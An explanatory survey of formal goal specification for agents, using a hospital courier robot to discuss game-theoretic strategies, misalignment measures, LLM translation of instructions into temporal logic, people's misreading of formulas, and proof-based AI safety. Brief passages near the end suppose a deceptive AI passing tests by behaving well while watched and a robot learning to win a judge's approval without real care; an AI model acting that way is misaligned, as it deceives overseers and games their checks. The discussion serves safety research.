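| Every agent makes its best effort and assumes that the others do too | Use the internal route, because the handler may simply deny the claim |

In the third setting, the algorithm removes every dominated strategy, then repeats this with the remaining strategies until nothing changes. This leaves each agent with a single largest set of allowed strategies. If the agents had to guarantee their goals, there might be several incompatible solutions or none.

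The corridor example shows how crude this method can be when goals are either true or false. Under `F delivered`, a robot that yields always delivers, whatever the other robot does, while a robot that goes may get stuck. Yielding therefore dominates going, so both robots yield and score 0.3. If the pass mark is above 0.6, only going can succeed, so both robots go and block each other. If the pass mark is between 0.3 and 0.6, neither choice dominates and the method allows every combination.

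The allowed strategies also serve as guardrails. If none of an agent's allowed strategies could have produced the events so far, the agent broke the rules with its last move. Building a monitor to detect this is 2EXPTIME-complete, but the time the monitor then needs to check a record of events grows linearly with the record's length.

But the guardrails don't require honesty. The process can't verify the type of trip, so a traveller with poor documents for a customer visit does best to call it internal. The guardrail accepts this and would flag a traveller who labelled the trip correctly, because correct labelling isn't a best-effort strategy for `F approved`. To require honesty, the organization would have to add truthful labelling to the traveller's goal. De Giacomo and colleagues offer a theoretical framework without experiments, and they assume every agent can see everything that has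 happened.

### Context as a function

In the corridor, B's choice determines what each of A's choices would lead to. Higher-order game theory, which Jules Hedges and colleagues developed, defines an agent's context as a function p that gives the outcome of each choice the agent could make. The other agents' strategies and the environment are already part of p. An agent's goal is a rule that takes the whole function p and returns the choices the agent would accept. The theory is "higher-order" because this rule has a function as its input.

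One such rule is to maximize a score, where the agent accepts x if p(x) is at least as high as p(y) for every alternative y. Another is to accept x if p(x) = x. For example, the robot might use this rule if x is the door where it waits, p(x) is the door the nurse then opens, and it wants the two to match.

| Nurse | p(left) | p(right) | Choices the robot accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens the left door | left | left | left |
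| Always opens the right door | right | right | right |
| Opens the robot's door | left | right | left and right |
| Opens the other door | right | left | none |

Whether the outcome "the left door opens" is good or bad depends on where the robot is waiting. A designer could also handle this with ordinary scores by including the robot's position in the outcome. That doesn't work as easily for a goal such as "get at least a quarter of the best score possible here", because whether a score of 0.3 is acceptable depends on what the robot could have achieved with other choices.

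An equilibrium now means that each agent accepts its own choice in the context that the other agents' choices create. In the context where B yields, A scores 1 for going and 0.3 for yielding. A robot that maximizes its score accepts only going. A robot satisfied with a quarter of the best score accepts both, because 0.3 is more than 0.25. Two such robots therefore have an extra equilibrium in which both yield.

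This approach lets the hospital express goals that depend on the circumstances, such as the share of the best possible clearance. But applying it requires knowing p. The robot's log records only the outcome of the choice it made, so the hospital needs a model to judge the alternatives.

### Goals that change in conversation

So far, each agent has kept its goal while the context changed, but people often change their goals when they talk to each other. *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) models this with a theory from psychiatry developed for family therapy.

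The theory divides all the options into four groups: those both sides want, those only the agent wants, those only the other side wants, and those neither mentioned. After the conversation, the agent keeps or drops each group as a whole, which gives 2⁴ = 16 relational styles. In one example, Fred wants to play cards or watch a film, and Barney suggests a film or tea in the garden. If Fred keeps only the shared options, they watch the film. If he keeps only what neither mentioned, they go out.

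Suppose the courier proposes a delivery at 10 or 11 o'clock, the nurse asks for 11 or 12, and the only other slot is at 1.

| Relational style | What the courier will now accept |
|---|---|
| Keeps only what they share | 11 |
| Keeps its own view | 10 or 11 |
| Adopts the other's view | 11 or 12 |
| Accepts both views | 10, 11 or 12 |
| Rejects everything the other wants | 10 or 1 |
| Takes only what neither mentioned | 1 |

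De Giacomo and Lespérance combine these styles with a theory of prioritized goals. The agent goes through its goals from highest to lowest priority, choosing each one that is compatible with what it knows and with the goals it has already chosen, and skipping the rest. For example, if the courier's first priority is to keep its distance and a crowd makes that incompatible with an 11 o'clock delivery, it skips the delivery goal and considers the next one. A skipped goal stays on the list, so the courier can return to it if the crowd leaves.

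The model is meant to describe how people behave, including when they are irrational, and is intended for companions and game characters as well as assistants. A hospital would probably not want a courier that rejects whatever a nurse suggests. A courier that always adopts the other's view is also risky, because a visitor could persuade it to take medicine to the wrong ward. Conversation should not be able to change limits such as `G ¬close`.

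A change of goal also changes the verdict. If the courier adopts the nurse's view and delivers at 12, it meets its new goal but fails its original one. To judge it properly, the hospital needs a record of both goals and of who asked for the change.

### How much a group disagrees

Even if the courier does what the nurse wants, it may not do what the patients or the pharmacy want. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) define a group's misalignment on a particular issue as the probability that two randomly chosen members, whether people or machines, have conflicting goals on that issue. They note that a social media algorithm, for example, may be well aligned with its company's shareholders on profit and badly aligned with some of its users on disinformation.

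In the simplest case, each member has at most one goal on the issue, any two different goals conflict, and members without a goal conflict with nobody. For a group of n members in which n₁ want one thing and n₂ want another, the misalignment is

`2 · n₁ · n₂ / n²`

With more than two goals, misalignment is the sum of the same term over every pair of goals. Suppose ten people and machines work on a ward by day. Six want deliveries before lunch, three want them after lunch, and one doesn't mind. The misalignment on delivery times is 2 × 6 × 3/100 = 0.36. All ten agree on keeping half a metre from patients, so the misalignment on that is 0. At night only four of them are there, evenly split over delivery times, so the misalignment on delivery times rises to 0.5 even though nobody has changed their mind.

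The formula has a small flaw. Kierans and colleagues say they choose the two members without replacement, but dividing by n² allows the same member to be chosen twice. A group of two with opposite goals therefore scores 0.5 instead of 1, even though its only possible pair conflicts. For the day shift, the corrected figure is 0.4 instead of 0.36.

More importantly, the measure counts every pair equally. Suppose nine people want the medicine locked away and the robot carrying it has the goal of leaving it on the counter. The misalignment is 2 × 9 × 1/100 = 0.18, lower than on the night shift's question about delivery times. The hospital should also calculate how likely a randomly chosen person is to disagree with the robot, which here is 100 per cent.

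## Turning instructions into formulas and checking the result

Hospital staff won't write `F delivered ∧ G ¬close`. They will say something like "Bring the medicine before noon and don't disturb anyone", and a person or a program has to turn that into a formula. Let `noon` hold from twelve o'clock onwards, and let `disturbs` hold whenever the robot wakes, startles or interrupts somebody. Two possible translations are

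1. `F (delivered ∧ ¬noon) ∧ G ¬disturbs`
2. `F (delivered ∧ ¬noon ∧ ¬disturbs)`

Both formulas could be read as "the medicine arrives before noon without disturbing anyone". But the first forbids the robot from disturbing anyone at any time during the shift, while the second only requires one moment before noon when the packet is in the drawer and the robot isn't disturbing anyone.

| | 11:00 | 11:05 | 11:10 | 11:15 |
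|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | robot leaves the pharmacy | robot wakes a patient | packet is in the drawer | robot heads back |
| `delivered` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `noon` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `disturbs` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first formula is false of this trace and the second is true. Every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, so a perfect delivery satisfies both, and the nurse would have to see a flawed one to tell which formula the robot is using.

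### How language models translate

Engineers can get a language model to translate instructions into formulas in two main ways. They can put the rules of the logic and some worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), or train the model further on pairs of instructions and formulas (fine-tuning). Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested both in *SCP-NL2TL*, counting a translation as correct if it was equivalent to the benchmark's formula under a set of standard rewritings. The table gives the percentage of wrong translations. SpaTiaL is a temporal logic with spatial relations such as "inside" and "overlaps".

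| Translator | Logic | Simplest formulas | Middle | Most complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with 20 examples | STL | 42 | 43 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 with 20 examples | LTL | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B | SpaTiaL | 4 | 15 | 31 |

A small T5 model fine-tuned by the makers of the STL and LTL benchmark got only about 2 per cent wrong. GPT-5.2 is generally far more capable, so many of its errors probably come from not knowing the benchmark's conventions. The benchmark also pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator can get all of those right.

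Models often attach a time limit to the wrong operator. One of Wang and colleagues' examples, adapted to the courier, is "If the ward calls, keep the doorway clear, and this must always hold for the first 3 to 12 minutes." GPT-5.2's answer has the form `G[3,12] (call → clear)`, while the reference is `G (call → G[3,12] clear)`. The first formula applies only to calls in minutes 3 to 12 of the shift, whereas the second requires a clear doorway from 3 to 12 minutes after every call. A robot that blocks the doorway at minute 35 after a call at minute 30 violates only the second formula. In another example, two objects had to overlap for ten consecutive time units, and the model wrote a window from 20 to 30 where the reference has 0 to 10.

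The simplest LTL instructions had the highest error rate. Of those errors, 53 per cent were wrong operators and 42 per cent were problems of scope or nesting. Wang and colleagues explain that a six-word instruction contains little besides its operators, so nearly all the difficulty lies in arranging them. Longer instructions allow more mistakes of other kinds, such as a wrong "and" or "or".

### Refusing doubtful translations

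A hospital may prefer a translator that sometimes refuses to answer. Wang and colleagues add a layer that gives each translation a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and withholds it if the score is too high. The score is the average of two parts:

- **Back-translation.** A language model turns the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction. It rates the logical structure, the temporal operators, the time limits and the overall meaning. The misplaced time limit above got 95, 70, 40 and 68 out of 100. The average is about 68, so the suspicion is 0.32.
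- **Repetition.** The translator answers the same instruction five times, and a program counts how many answers belong to the largest group of equivalent formulas. If three of the five agree, the suspicion is 0.4.

The two parts catch different mistakes. When the STL translator's answers disagreed with one another, 78 per cent of its translations were wrong. When they all agreed, 37.5 per cent were still wrong, and only back-translation could catch those. A random wrong translation got a higher combined score than a random correct one about 71 per cent of the time for STL and LTL and 92 per cent of the time for SpaTiaL, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

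The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use examples with known answers to limit the error rate on new ones. Suppose the hospital has n such examples and will tolerate an error rate of α. If k of the examples are wrong translations that a given cut-off would accept, that cut-off is allowed when

`(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α`

The system uses the highest cut-off that meets this condition. With 200 examples and an α of 10 per cent, it may accept at most 19 wrong translations. If no cut-off qualifies, it refuses everything, as it did for LTL at an α of 10 per cent when Wang and colleagues pooled all the difficulty levels.

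The 10 per cent limit is a share of all instructions, including those the system refuses, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. For STL, the system accepted 34.7 per cent of instructions at this setting. If 10 in every 100 instructions may be both accepted and wrong, up to 29 per cent of the accepted formulas may be wrong, compared with 48 per cent without any refusals. For SpaTiaL, the system accepted 88.9 per cent, so at most about 11 per cent of the accepted formulas are wrong.

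The limit also holds only on average, and only if new instructions resemble the examples. A filter compares each new instruction with earlier ones and rejects any that look unusual, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no filter can detect every difference. For example, a hospital that calibrated the system on pharmacy orders shouldn't rely on the limit once night porters start using the system.

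ConformalNL2LTL, an earlier system that Wang and colleagues describe, builds the formula through a series of questions and passes any it is uncertain about to a stronger model or the user. This approach seems more suitable for "don't disturb anyone", because only the user can say whether the instruction covers the whole shift.

### Instructions about what agents can guarantee

Translation becomes harder when an instruction is about what several agents can bring about. "The robot and the nurse can guarantee the delivery" has two readings in alternating-time temporal logic:

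- each can do it alone: `⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F delivered ∧ ⟨⟨nurse⟩⟩ F delivered`
- they can do it together: `⟨⟨robot, nurse⟩⟩ F delivered`

In the game where they each pick a door at the same moment, the first reading is false and the second is true.

Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, built a dataset of 1,100 such sentences. Two experts wrote the sentences and their formulas by hand. Many of the sentences are deliberately awkward. Some leave words out, as in "and the rover can too", so the translator has to repeat the first agent's goal for the second. When a sentence has two legitimate readings, the translator must give both.

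On 218 test sentences, GPT-5.4 got 86 per cent right when given a few examples. The best fine-tuned model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, got 84 per cent, which is a statistical tie. Without fine-tuning or examples, the same Qwen model got 30 per cent, often because it used notation from other logics. On the 31 sentences with two readings, accuracy fell to 68 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 63 per cent for the fine-tuned Qwen. Typical mistakes were giving only one reading or merging the two. A hospital could run the fine-tuned model on its own computers to keep its instructions private.

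Aruta and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a formula had the right meaning, and tested six candidates for the job against 598 expert verdicts. Llama-3.3-70B did best, agreeing with the experts 82 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed 57 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 only 51 per cent, mostly because they rejected harmless changes of name, such as `patient_discharged` for `discharged`. The two experts had agreed with each other on 99.5 per cent of the cases.

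Wang and colleagues also use GPT-5.4 as their judge. Its bias against new names matters less there because their instructions and formulas share fixed placeholders. A poor judge would make the system refuse more good translations, but it wouldn't invalidate their limit, since the calibration accounts for the judge's mistakes.

Aruta and colleagues connected their translator to VITAMIN, a program that checks whether a formula holds in a model of several agents. VITAMIN rejects formulas that aren't well formed, but it can't detect when a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning. The translator doesn't cover Strategy Logic or statements about what agents know.

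*LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) has language models write whole sets of rules in the Event Calculus, a logic in which events make conditions true or false. For the courier, `delivered` would become true when the robot puts the packet in the drawer and be assumed to stay true until someone takes it out. Kouvaras and colleagues compare the generated rules with handwritten ones to estimate how much correction the generated rules need. They report high accuracy when the rules run on real and synthetic data.

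### How people misread formulas

Translation errors would matter less if staff could check the formulas themselves. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand LTL. Ninety students on a logic course first wrote and answered questions for one another, which showed what confused them. The researchers then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

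When putting a formula into English, the 57 students got 23 per cent of their answers wrong, the researchers 15 per cent and the last group 24 per cent. When writing a formula for an English sentence, the three groups got 47, 28 and 47 per cent wrong, respectively.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. For the courier, somebody might write `F (delivered ∧ ¬noon) ∧ ¬disturbs`, which forbids disturbing people only at the first instant, when the robot is still in the pharmacy. When reading formulas, people often took `φ U ψ` to be true even if ψ never happens, which is the meaning of weak until. Half of the 57 students did this at least once when translating formulas into English. Under that reading, `¬close U delivered` would be true of a robot that keeps its distance forever and never delivers anything.

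Others thought that φ must become false when ψ becomes true. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) present both interpretations in *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk about teaching LTL. The English word "until" allows both. "Wait in the lobby until the nurse arrives" suggests that the robot stops waiting when the nurse arrives, but `waiting U nurse_arrives` allows it to continue.

Even experts misjudge formulas. The formula `G(Red) U (not Red)` is true whenever the red light is off at the first instant, because U then requires nothing of its left-hand side. Greenman and colleagues, who mention that several students wrote this formula, call it unsatisfiable.

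A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), collected over 3,000 answers, including some from researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group | Does this trace satisfy the formula? | Describe the formula | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 27 | 48 | 66 |
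| The same course, after the lecture | 20 | 39 | 63 |
| Students on a course about LTLf agents, 2023 | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| The same course, 2024 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| Symposium participants | 8 | 20 | 34 |

The groups answered different questions, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but within each row judging a trace was easiest and writing a formula was hardest. The last three groups also had to say which laws of LTL still hold on finite traces. For example, `¬X a` and `X ¬a` are equivalent in LTL but not in LTLf, because at the last instant the first is true and the second is false. The symposium participants got 21 per cent of these questions wrong.

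### Can people tell whether a formula is good enough?

Someone who approves a robot's goal needs to know whether every trace that satisfies it is acceptable, not just whether one trace satisfies it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people could judge this. Their 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, with an STL specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

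On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants were biased towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications, but they also usually accepted those that allowed blue to lose, which is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Someone who checked the second formula for "don't disturb anyone" this way would imagine a quiet delivery and approve the formula.

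Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but people who had it were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment used a new task and paid only about 67 cents for each correct answer, so it doesn't measure how well a trained safety team would do. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that described temporal logic as understandable to people, and none had tested whether people other than the authors could interpret the formulas.

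Practice may not solve the problem. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), participants got 65 per cent right on average. Active learning, with or without feedback on their answers, made no significant difference.

### Paraphrases, examples and tests

Showing people English instead of symbols may not help them check a specification more accurately. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, which suggests that the symbols weren't the main difficulty. A paraphrase can also bring back the ambiguity that the formula removed, as with "until" and "without disturbing anyone". Paraphrases seem more useful for an automatic first check, where a program compares thousands of them with the original instructions, than for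 a nurse who has to approve one formula.

Example traces rely on the task that people do best. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that shows engineers example signals for a formula they have written, so they can see where it differs from what they intended and revise it. The researchers used it to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found that it helped even people with a background in logic. This is encouraging, but it is one team's experience with its own task, and Siu and colleagues proposed examples as a remedy without testing them.

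To choose examples that distinguish two candidate formulas, φ and ψ, a program can search for a trace that satisfies `φ ∧ ¬ψ` or `ψ ∧ ¬φ`. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent and nobody has to choose between them. Otherwise, the program can show the trace to the nurse and ask whether that delivery would be all right. For "don't disturb anyone", it might find the run in which the robot wakes a patient at 11:05. The candidates could come from the repeated translations that Wang and colleagues already collect. But if every candidate makes the same mistake, this method won't reveal it, and someone has to think of other traces to try.

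Testing goes further by giving the formula to a robot, in simulation or in an empty ward, and watching what it does. Tests can expose tricks that no one thought to ask about, like jamming a door, and a vacuity check can flag some of the empty successes. But a test shows only what one strategy does in the situations tried. A robot might pass every test with the second formula because it happens to be quiet, and a later robot that finds a faster route past the sleeping patients would satisfy the same formula.

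A sensible order would be to paraphrase first, because it takes little effort, then ask about a few traces on which the candidates disagree, and then run tests. No study has compared the three remedies on the same instructions, so the case for this order is indirect.

### Sub-goals for language models

Language models can also do part of the work toward a goal. In *Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems* (July 2026), Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos propose giving them only well-defined sub-goals. They start from a goal model, a diagram that breaks a large goal into smaller ones. The agent must achieve every sub-goal in an AND-refinement but only one in an OR-refinement. A person, an ordinary program or a language model is responsible for each sub-goal.

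In one example, a program runs the process of arranging a meeting. It can collect people's availability by email or with an online poll. If it uses email, a language model reads the replies and returns three lists for each person: times when they are available, times they prefer, and times they could manage if necessary. Another program, such as a constraint solver, then picks the time. The language model never decides the order of the steps or which participants to contact.

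Banihashemi and colleagues translate the diagram into IndiGolog, a programming language based on a logic of actions. Its interpreter can search for a run that breaks a safety rule, such as "never choose a time before collecting constraints from all important participants". It can also check whether some run reaches the goal under given assumptions. Both checks look at the order and effects of actions, so they work even though nobody can see inside the language model.

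The interpreter can't check whether the lists match the emails. `extractedConstraints` becomes true as soon as the language model returns its lists, and the program counts everything on the first list as available. If someone writes "any day but Tuesday" and the model puts Tuesday on that list, the program treats Tuesday as available and can still prove that it followed every rule. The language model acts as a sensor here, so its mistakes cause the same problem as the faulty labels discussed earlier.

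For the courier, a language model could read messages from the ward and return a drug, a destination and a deadline. A program could confirm that the drug is in stock, that the destination exists and that the deadline is in the future, but it could not confirm that "before noon" meant noon today. Banihashemi and colleagues list as open questions how accurate such interpretations are and whether users should check them. Their paper describes a design and reports no experiments.

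### How much safety can a formula carry?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with a formal specification of what counts as safe, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The verifier may produce a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

Their strongest argument is that tests cover only the situations somebody tried, while a proof covers every situation in the model. Checking a proof is also usually much easier than finding one. People could therefore let an AI system they don't trust produce both the plan and the proof, and rely only on a simple program that checks the proof. A deceptive system could pass a test by behaving well while people watch, but that wouldn't make an invalid proof pass the checker.

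Andrew Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols in a model, not about the world, and that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model in enough detail. For example, engineers could define `disturbs` for the courier robot as making noise above 50 decibels, and prove that the robot never does so. The proof would still hold if the robot silently approached a bed at three in the morning and terrified the patient.

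Supporters can answer that a specification with a wide margin doesn't have to describe harm exactly. The hospital can keep robots out of bedrooms at night without defining fear. A wide margin works for many physical dangers, but it makes the robot less useful, because a robot kept out of bedrooms can't bring medicine to a patient who needs it at 3 a.m. For harms such as manipulation, it is hard to say which measurable quantity should have the margin.

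A proof means that people have to check the specification instead of the system's behaviour, but participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment usually failed to notice that a specification allowed a loss. Specialists with months to review a nuclear plant's safety rules would surely do better than volunteers in a short experiment, but they would also face much longer specifications than the experiment's, which had at most 49 symbols.

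A third group would rather use standards written in ordinary language, as the law does. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that designers should build AI agents to obey a broad range of existing laws, even when a user orders them to do otherwise. Laws already exist, and in a democracy they come from a process that people accept as legitimate. They also contain deliberately open standards such as "reasonable care", which can cover cases their drafters never imagined. A rule that the courier must take reasonable care not to disturb patients covers the silent visit at three in the morning but allows an exception for a patient who needs the medicine then.

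The standard is difficult to use because somebody has to apply it, often after the harm is done. If a language model applies it while the robot is moving, its judgement may be unreliable. The judges that Aruta and colleagues tested agreed with experts in 51 to 82 per cent of cases on whether two formulas meant the same, which is a much narrower question than what care is reasonable. A robot that learns to satisfy such a judge may also learn to get its approval without taking reasonable care. Defenders of ordinary language can reply that formulas also depend on interpretation. Whoever wrote "50 decibels" interpreted "disturb" once, for every patient and every night, and nobody reconsiders that decision for each new case.

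Proofs seem reasonable where people can measure the danger and agree on a limit, such as half a metre or a maximum speed, with open standards for the rest. The goal models of Banihashemi and colleagues divide the work similarly, using provable rules for the order of steps and a language model to work out what people meant. Open standards would then still cover most of the harms Dickson has in mind.

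The work from 2026 improves parts of the specification step but doesn't provide the complete chain that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues can limit how often a wrong formula reaches the robot, and Aruta and colleagues can pass a translated goal straight to a program that checks it, but neither group supplies the model of the world. A chain of guarantees also can't be stronger than its weakest part. If up to 10 per cent of instructions may lead to a wrong formula, up to 10 per cent may still make the courier do something nobody asked for, even if it provably satisfies every formula it receives.
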